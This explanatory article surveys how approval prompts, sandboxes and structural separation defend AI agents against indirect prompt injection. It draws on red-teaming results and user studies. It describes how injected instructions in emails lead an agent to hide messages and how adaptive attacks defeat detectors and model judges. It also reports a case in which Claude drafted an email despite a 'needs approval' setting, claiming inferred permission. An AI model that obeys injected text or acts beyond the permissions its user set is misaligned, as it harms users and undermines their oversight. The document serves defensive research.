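# Human approval prompts and structural separation as defences for AI agents against prompt injection

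## What problem do approval prompts and structural separation address?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a file store or a web browser, that takes several steps to finish a task. It reads text written by people other than its user, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in such text to make the agent follow them as if they came from its user. Approval prompts and structural separation are two defences against this attack. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an agent's action before it runs. Structural separation means building the agent so that ordinary program code outside the model prevents third-party text from determining which actions run.

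### A mail assistant and a hidden instruction

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of the tools it may use. It responds with a tool call, which is a request to run one operation with given arguments, such as searching the inbox for unread messages. Software around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final reply to the user. Some tool calls only read data, while those that change something or send data out, such as deleting a file or making a payment, are called consequential actions.

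*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a user asks a mail assistant to check for urgent messages. One message looks like marketing, but its sender has included an instruction for the assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the assistant does both and gives the user a normal-looking summary of the remaining mail. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant. A log of the tool calls would show that the notice was marked as read, but these logs are long and hard to follow, and most users look only at the final reply.

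Other injections can steal a user's sensitive data or run malicious code, two of the possible harms listed in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI calls the attack agent hijacking. Researchers often call it indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through untrusted content rather than the chat window. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written.

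### Why the model follows the instruction

A language model takes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. That sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of the marketing email. Markers can show where each part begins and ends, but the model has only learned to take them into account, and nothing forces it to.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces prompt injection to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but Willison wrote in April 2025 that language models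 had no reliable equivalent.

An agent that ignored all outside text could not do many of the tasks users give it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of agents under attack, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and another in which the agent must find a colleague's email address on a web page before sending an invitation. In both, the agent has to carry out a consequential action using details from a document that the user did not write.

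The agent's authority turns a misreading into damage. The mail assistant has access to the user's mailbox, so a tool call that began as a sentence in a stranger's email runs with the user's permissions. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its permissions on behalf of an outsider who lacks them, because it cannot tell whose request it is serving. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, observe that an injected agent re-creates this problem. The sender of the marketing email cannot open the user's mailbox but can act through the assistant, because the mail server cannot distinguish the call that the sender wanted from the calls that the user wanted.

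### Who is trusted and who is not

The usual threat model in research on these defences assumes that the user and the operator, who sets the agent up, mean no harm, that the tools work as described, and that the attacker controls some of the content the tools return. Aljumaily and colleagues treat the user's request as the only trusted statement of what the user wants, and they count an attack as successful when the agent takes any consequential action that the request does not authorise. By that measure, the change to the deadline notice is a successful attack, but the omission from the summary is not, because it involves no tool call. The omission may still hurt the user just as much.

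In this threat model, Aljumaily and colleagues exclude attacks on the tools themselves, the software that enforces the rules and the channel through which a person gives approval. Jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model past its developer's restrictions, are a separate problem from prompt injection, though researchers often test defences against both.

### Defences that ask the model to resist

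The most common response has been to make the model better at ignoring injected text. The simplest version adds a warning to the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text, and spotlighting marks outside text to show the model where it came from. Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions from less trusted sources. Another model, called a detector, can scan what the tools return and stop the agent when it finds a suspected injection.

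These measures make attacks succeed less often. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which spotlighting cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) from above 50% to below 2% on OpenAI's GPT models. In their own tests on two small open-weights models, a warning in the prompt reduced the share of attack episodes in which the model obeyed the injected instruction from 67% to 65% for the smaller model and from 86% to 55% for the larger. Spotlighting combined with a detector reduced it to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger.

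All of those numbers come from static attacks, which the tester writes in advance and does not change. Real attackers can study a defence and revise their text until something works. Adaptive tests imitate this process. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive tests on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

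Willison's objection to detectors explains why such a collapse is possible. A filter that catches 99% of known injections still leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and nobody would accept that failure rate in a defence against SQL injection. Detectors can also raise false alarms. The one that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024 raised so many that the agent finished noticeably fewer legitimate tasks.

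### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack. The best public evidence comes from a competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI developers and from government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, most of them released in 2025. The 41 scenarios covered office-style tools, coding and the control of a computer screen. In nearly all of them, an attack counted only if the model's final reply also hid what had happened. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

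Dziemian and colleagues present these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider would rarely know that much. However, the rates are per attempt, and attackers can try again. At 0.5%, two hundred attempts yield one success on average. Participants eventually broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

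One family of nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues infer from this that the weakness lies in how language models in general follow instructions, and they call for defences built into the surrounding system in addition to further training.

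Newer models have improved again. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and that on a broader Gray Swan test the rate after 15 attempts fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Attacks hidden in content that the agent processes remain harder to stop than attacks typed directly into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that hidden attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, compared with about 0.05% for direct ones. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than Sol.

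Such reports are harder to use for ranking companies. A VentureBeat comparison of safety documents from the first half of 2026 found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent use and OpenAI for one. The companies also used different attacks and counted repeated attempts differently. The tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces a model trained to attack other models so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds, states that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. An attack success rate of one or two per cent may look tolerable for a single user, but an agent that handles thousands of outside messages a day gives attackers far more chances.

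### What AgentDojo measures

Much of the research on structural separation reports results on AgentDojo, a test environment from Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of tasks a user might give and a list of goals an attacker might have, and every pairing of a task with a goal in the same setting is one security case. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings.

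In each security case, the injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language model to judge the outcome because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

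Researchers use the benchmark to measure three rates. The completion rate without an attack is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly. The completion rate under attack is the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task without any harmful side effect. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A defence has to keep completion high and attack success low, since an agent that refused every action would block every attack but complete no tasks.

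A good AgentDojo score does not establish that a defence would withstand a determined attacker. AgentDojo is designed to let others add new attacks, but many evaluations reuse the ones it came with. A low attack success rate in those evaluations shows little more than resistance to known text. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly self-contained. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a model that screens each tool call, uses AgentDojo alongside a newer benchmark called AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer workflows, tasks that require the agent to revise its plan partway through, and outside content with helpful instructions that the agent should follow. Those helpful instructions matter because a defence can score well on AgentDojo by treating every outside instruction as hostile.

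An early AgentDojo result suggests that structural separation can help against prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues had the agent choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted content, then removed the rest. For example, an agent asked to summarise mail could read messages but not send them. This restriction lowered the attack success rate to 7.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

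### Who decides whether an action runs

Defences inside the model leave the decision with the component that reads the attacker's text. Approval prompts and structural separation both move that decision elsewhere, but to different places. An approval prompt gives it to a person. If the mail assistant had to ask before marking the deadline notice as read, the user could refuse, provided they read the request and realised they had never asked for this. The person can draw on knowledge that isn't available to any program, including what they meant. But they can also be tired or in a hurry, and Aljumaily and colleagues note that an attacker can wear a reviewer down with repeated requests.

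Structural separation leaves the decision to code, which applies the same rule however persuasive the email is. Willison illustrates this with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. In the example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and another, which has no access to tools, extracts the address from the email. Code records that the address came from an untrusted source and checks it against a policy, a rule about which tool calls may run. If the user already trusts the address, the system sends the reminder without asking. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

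## How do approval prompts work, and what is the case for them?

The program around the model determines whether to show a person an approval prompt and what the prompt displays. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a good example because Anthropic has documented each step.

### From a proposed action to its execution

Suppose a programmer has asked Claude Code to fix a bug, and the next step is to run the project's tests. The model produces a tool call containing `npm test`, which the computer would run as if the programmer had typed it.

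Claude Code compares the command with a list of rules that the programmer can edit. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the rules that forbid actions, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow actions, and the first match decides. A broad prohibition therefore overrides a narrower permission. Commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without a prompt. If no rule applies and the session is in Manual mode, in which the person reviews actions, Claude Code asks for approval. Ordinary code makes this check, so an injected instruction does not remove the prompt just by persuading the model.

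The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that lets commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt in this and later sessions on the same project. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and hands later decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. "No" refuses the command and normally stops the agent. If the programmer adds a comment to the refusal, Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason, and the agent continues with the task. A comment added to "Yes" reaches the model only after the action has run, so it cannot impose a condition on that action.

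Once the programmer agrees, Claude Code runs the command. The program must run exactly the action that the person approved, because the approval does not cover a changed version of it.

### What triggers a prompt

Few people could work with an agent that asked about every action, so developers have to decide which actions are worth an interruption. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found several approaches. Some products ask by default. Others ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, or when the user has written a rule that requires it. Microsoft's agent framework lets developers set the agent to ask when its confidence falls below a threshold.

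OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval before going outside its sandbox, a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the usual setup, in which Codex can read files, make edits and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A user can also choose a stricter setting, in which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, or turn prompts off. Sandboxes can greatly reduce the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer in Claude Code.

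A sandbox does not help much with a mailbox or a calendar, where actions happen on someone else's server. For connected apps, Codex always asks for approval when the tool's description marks the action as destructive. This safeguard depends on accurate descriptions. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires developers to treat such markings as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

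A more selective approach is to estimate the risk of each action and ask the user to approve only the risky ones. Wang and colleagues report that RTBAS, a research system that does this, prevented all the targeted attacks in its tests and lost only 2% of its usefulness. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

A person can catch only the actions that trigger a prompt. A mail assistant that asked for approval only before sending or deleting messages would have marked the deadline notice in the earlier example as read without asking.

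### How much one answer covers

Most products ask the user to approve one command or tool call at a time. This gives the user something specific to judge, but Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts.

Plan approval replaces many of these prompts with one decision. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent reads files and writes a plan while the program normally blocks its edits. The programmer can change the plan, ask for more work on it or approve it. When approving it, the programmer also chooses whether to review each edit or leave later actions to the automated reviewer. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of the plan and then of the finished code changes.

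A plan lets the person see how the steps fit together, which is hard to tell from a single command. But if the agent read untrusted content before planning, the plan itself may serve the attacker. If it reads such content after the person approves the plan, an injection may lead it to do something else. Plan approval therefore protects the user only if something also checks the later actions.

An answer can also cover the rest of a session, or every later session. Wang and colleagues warn that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do without asking, and that users rarely narrow these permissions later. To limit this problem, Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything the approval would allow, and approvals for file edits expire at the end of the session. Even with these limits, a command that is appropriate today may not be appropriate next month.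 Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may be approving out of fatigue.

People could instead set their rules before the agent starts, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, let 35 people without a software background do this. Each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions that the rules could have settled still led to prompts.

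### What the person sees

A person can judge only what the prompt shows. In the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the least informative prompts asked whether to allow an action and gave almost no context. Others showed the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people would not. Some added an explanation of the risk, and some showed file changes line by line. The most informative prompts were usually for file edits and plans. Prompts about single commands were far more common and tended to contain one line of raw text.

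If the mail assistant asked only whether to "modify a message", the prompt would be nearly useless, but including the subject line of the deadline notice would give the user a reason to refuse. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, so that users can notice data leaking by accident or through an attack.

People may read only part of even a detailed prompt. Salerno and colleagues found that, of the 107 survey participants who answered questions about permissions, 32% checked which file a request named and 25% focused on the command or the title. Designers therefore have good reason to put the recipient, the amount or the affected file where people already look. The prompt's wording also has to make the action's effect clear. One interviewee described approving an action, only for the agent to do something different from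 what they expected.

Products also differ in the answers they offer. Some accept only yes or no, and many can remember a yes. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person edit the details of an action before approving it. This is useful when an action is correct except for its recipient, since refusing it would also block the legitimate part of the task.

### How common approval prompts are

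Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 products had approval prompts as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let them write policies. Many products combined these measures. Only five of the 59 research papers proposed a form of runtime approval, while 13 proposed a form of written policy. Eight proposed trust labels for data or tools, which none of the products offered users.

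The count comes from public documents, so it shows which features companies described, but not how often people used them or whether they worked as described. Several of the products with approval prompts also had a setting that skipped the prompts.

Technical standards also encourage approval prompts. Since its November 2024 version, the Model Context Protocol specification has stated that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2024). This is a recommendation, since such documents use "must" for requirements, and the protocol leaves the design of the interface to each application.

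### What happens when someone tries the settings

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents rather than relying on documentation alone. They also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from research papers and distinct from the 21 products that Wang and colleagues counted. They included only proposals that let permissions differ between users, since one person may want an agent to send passport details to a travel company and another may never want that.

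Only three of the proposals rely on asking the user in real time. Two of these, IsolateGPT and GAAP, save the answer and apply it to later requests, while the third, PRUDENTIA, asks the user whether to override its default policies. More than half of the proposals are designed to spare users the work of specifying permissions. Six let people write rules in everyday language, and another six predict permissions from the current task or from past decisions.

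Low effort and reliable enforcement were hard to combine in these designs. Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other proposals learned new rules from the user's answers, but the user could not prevent or undo the changes.

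For the commercial agents, the researchers created test accounts and granted the agents access to a Gmail inbox or a local folder. They gave each agent the same kind of task under every available setting, then withdrew the permission to see whether the agent lost access. They ran the tests in late May and early June 2026.

Four of the five agents used approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve such actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings at all. It opened Gmail freely, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

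In the Claude chatbot, users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. A browser log listed the action as requiring no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but the setting had led the user to expect a prompt. Only blocking the tool reliably prevented such actions.

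Once a session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers could not revoke it from within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old one kept it, and users could reopen it. Codex was more transparent, with an automated reviewer that was off by default and that the user could switch on for the whole session.

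These findings cover only a few weeks, the products change quickly, and the researchers could not inspect the code. Even so, the findings show that counting features can mislead, because an agent can have an approval setting and still act without asking. A user who trusts the setting may also supervise the agent less closely.

### Imprecise requests and missing context

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in these decisions even as models improve. They see the central problem as telling whether an action matches what the user intended. A request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change, whether it may install software or how much disruption the user would accept. An automated check that judges actions against the request will have the same gaps.

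This is a sound objection to relying on the request alone, but it does not lead directly to approval prompts. As evidence, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and others of software tasks with missing details, where letting the agent ask for clarification raised task success by up to 74%. Those questions were about what the user wanted, and the study measured completed work rather than attacks prevented. An approval prompt is a narrower question, often put to the user in the middle of the task, and Wang and colleagues suggest moving some of these questions to the start. Many injected actions also call for no fine judgement. For example, a request to summarise mail does not authorise a payment to a stranger, however loosely the user worded it.

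A stronger version of the argument is that only the user has some of the necessary information. A user may know that a colleague has left the company, or that a file must stay private, without having told the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that a more capable model cannot supply a fact it has never received.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 people about whether they would share data with an agent in various imagined situations, then built a preliminary model that predicted such decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Much of what people decide can therefore be predicted without asking them each time. The model was still wrong in about one case in seven, and an attacker would look for those cases. A correctly predicted decision can also be unwise, since a model that learns from careless approvals will reproduce them. The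 result supports asking less often and reserving prompts for decisions that depend on something only the user knows.

### Attacks on the judge

AgentDojo's designers avoided model judges out of concern that an injection may fool the judge as well as the agent. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about defences that use model judges. They call the problem a circular dependency and argue that it will persist as both models improve. They also cite evidence that models trained specifically as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data.

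The argument is strongest when the judge reads the same untrusted content as the agent, which developers can avoid. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic removes tool results from the judge's input, which consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Instructions on a hostile web page therefore cannot reach the judge directly. They can still influence the actions the agent proposes, which the judge reads, so the separation reduces the problem without removing it.

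The weakness of model judges is a reason to want a different kind of check, but it doesn't show how good a check a person provides. People can be influenced too. If the agent writes the description shown in the approval prompt, an injection that controls the agent may also affect what the person reads.

### Consent and inference

Wang and colleagues also argue that permissions are more reliable when users state them directly than when a model infers them. When a user permits an agent to read only one folder, ordinary code can apply that decision exactly. A model that has to decide whether a system file is relevant to a bug must guess at the user's circumstances and tolerance for risk.

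The example is convincing, but it concerns a written rule. To answer an approval prompt, a person must work out what a command will do and whether the job requires it. The person makes this inference instead of the model, and may have only a line of text to go on and a few seconds to decide.

Yan's experiment illustrates the difference. One group of 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions during an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, and participants approved 40.3% of the requests for them. Some of these approvals may have been real consent. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well appreciate. The experiment also had no attacker. But the result means that approval alone doesn't show that an action was part of the original request. Salerno and colleagues therefore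 recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent may do and what the user intended it to do.

### What wide adoption can establish

The last argument for approval prompts comes from industry practice. Wang and colleagues describe the 21 products as a natural experiment in which companies working separately all kept people involved in security decisions, and none adopted the research designs that automatically check each action against the user's intent. They infer that human participation provides reliability that automated methods could not yet match.

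Adoption is good evidence that companies can build a feature and that customers will tolerate it, but weak evidence that the feature stops attacks. A natural experiment would compare outcomes between products with and without approval prompts, which the survey does not do. Companies may also favour prompts because they are easy to add, or because they leave the final decision with the customer. The industry's preferences can also change. Claude Code, for example, now normally starts with an automated reviewer instead of routine prompts.

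Wang and colleagues call current human participation "broken" and describe users who become "OK-button machines". They propose making human decisions fewer and better informed. Michael and Roesner agree that users need control, but put more weight on enforcement that does not depend on frequent answers from the user. To measure how much prompts protect users, researchers need to know how many harmful requests reach people and how often people refuse them.

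## How do people handle approval prompts in everyday work?

Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt they see. In March, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the share had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented.

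The figures come from real use, so they don't depend on what people remember or admit. But they cover only one product, and Anthropic published them while explaining why an automated reviewer should take over routine approvals. Anthropic did not state in either post which users or weeks the percentages cover.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but it also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Suppose the user should refuse 5 of every 1,000 requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Actual users refuse about 30 in every 1,000. Those 30 could include all five of the requests they should refuse or none of them, because people also refuse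 when they change their minds or want the agent to try another approach.

Nobody knows what share of requests are harmful, but it is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' software made through the company's API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and most of those were presumably intended. OpenAI similarly reports that its automated reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox in a March 2026 sample of the company's internal Codex use.

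The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret. It means the refusal rate fell by more than half, which may be because people paid less attention. But models may also have improved and proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or a different mix of people may have been answering prompts after the automated reviewer became available in March.

To judge how well approval prompts protect people, researchers need to know what share of harmful requests people refuse. Ordinary usage records don't show this unless someone identifies which requests were harmful, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers encountered one planted dangerous command.

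The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users will push back on an agent, but rejecting a plan is often part of improving it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described going through several rounds with the agent and questioning details such as how it had arranged the folders. A plan also contains many choices that a developer might dislike, while a prompt to run the tests contains almost none. We therefore can't infer from the gap between 39% and 3% how much more carefully people read plans, or whether they would notice a step that an attacker had inserted.

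### Permissions that remove the prompt

An approval rate counts only the prompts that appear, and many Claude Code users have reduced the number they see. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command such as `npm test`. The 62% therefore includes users who stopped the prompts for a single test command, who gave up much less oversight than those who turned them all off.

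As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for a script interpreter such as Python or Node. If these are shares of all active command-line users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one.

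Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as almost equivalent, because an agent that can run any script can do most of what its user can do on the computer.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had uploaded to public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 14.5% of the files, the agent could run any Python script without asking, and in 22.2% it could delete files. Only 1.1% contained any rule that forbade an action. The Python figure is well below Anthropic's 43% for interpreters, but UpGuard counted files, each covering one project, rather than people, and it published its results in January, five months before Anthropic's count. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published them may not be typical.

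Broad permissions seem to be less common in settings that teams share. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public repositories for *Scanning the Harness* and found broad permission to run commands in 2.5% of them. This may be because personal rules build up as users choose "don't ask again" during work. UpGuard points out that such a rule has to cover the next variation of the command, and in practice it may cover every variation.

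A broad rule can be reasonable when a developer runs the agent on a disposable machine with no private data, because there is little to lose. Of the survey participants who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the sessions without prompts ran in such an environment.

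### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. The survey ran in August and September 2026 and recruited participants through social media, referrals and the paid-survey site Prolific. Most participants lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

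Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share for any single kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Developers appear to take more care with secrets, but the category they examine least is important for prompt injection, because those connections can bring in an attacker's text and send out private data.

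Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. About half of the participants (105 developers) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other participants. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

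Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can compare code with the old version after the agent has written it, but have to judge an action before it happens, often in the middle of other work, and its effects may never show up in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without careful review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

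Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey captured only one moment, and the second group had only 46 people, so the result doesn't mean that warnings make people careless. But it also doesn't support the idea that telling developers about attacks will be enough to make them read prompts.

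Participants who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review actions less before approving them, so the people who delegate the most may pay the least attention to approval prompts.

These findings are self-reported. Wu and colleagues did not ask about rules that approve actions in advance, so some answers may describe prompts that never appeared. They also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and the risk is low. Their results therefore describe a habit, and it remains unknown how many harmful actions people approved because of it.

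Salerno and colleagues asked more directly whether people read permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet when asked about their attention to permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention. The gap suggests that the wording of the question matters a good deal, and people may well describe themselves as more careful than they are.

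In the interviews that came before the survey, one developer described worrying about permissions at first but no longer caring after seeing many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing the agent produced. A third still checked each request before answering and found it exhausting. These accounts are consistent with approval fatigue, in which a person's attention declines as the prompts add up, but 18 interviews can't establish how common it is.

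In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This selective checking is a sensible use of limited time, and it would probably catch an agent that suddenly asked to delete a folder during a spelling check. It works less well when a harmful request resembles the routine ones around it.

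Refusing a request can also leave users unsure what the agent is doing. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that it may have found a permitted way to finish the job. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach.

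Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Like Wu and colleagues, they rely on self-reported evidence.

### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Experienced users let the agent run with fully automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

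Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, follow the task's progress, and step in when something looks wrong.

The interpretation is plausible, but other explanations also fit the records. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting its settings to suit them. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start. Finally, users who have turned off prompts have to interrupt to stop actions they could previously have refused, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals.

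Even if experienced users pay attention, they may not be looking for attacks. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists concerns security. Similarly, 65% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

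Interrupting also takes time, so a person can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong files but may not be able to stop one that sends an email in a second. The mail assistant in the earlier example would have marked the deadline notice as read before most people could react, even if they were watching.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They concentrated on setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. To save time on the review, they used shortcuts such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries. A developer relying on these shortcuts would not notice if the agent had sent a file to a stranger and left the code unchanged. A log of the agent's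 actions might show this, but only 20% of Wu and colleagues' participants kept or checked one.

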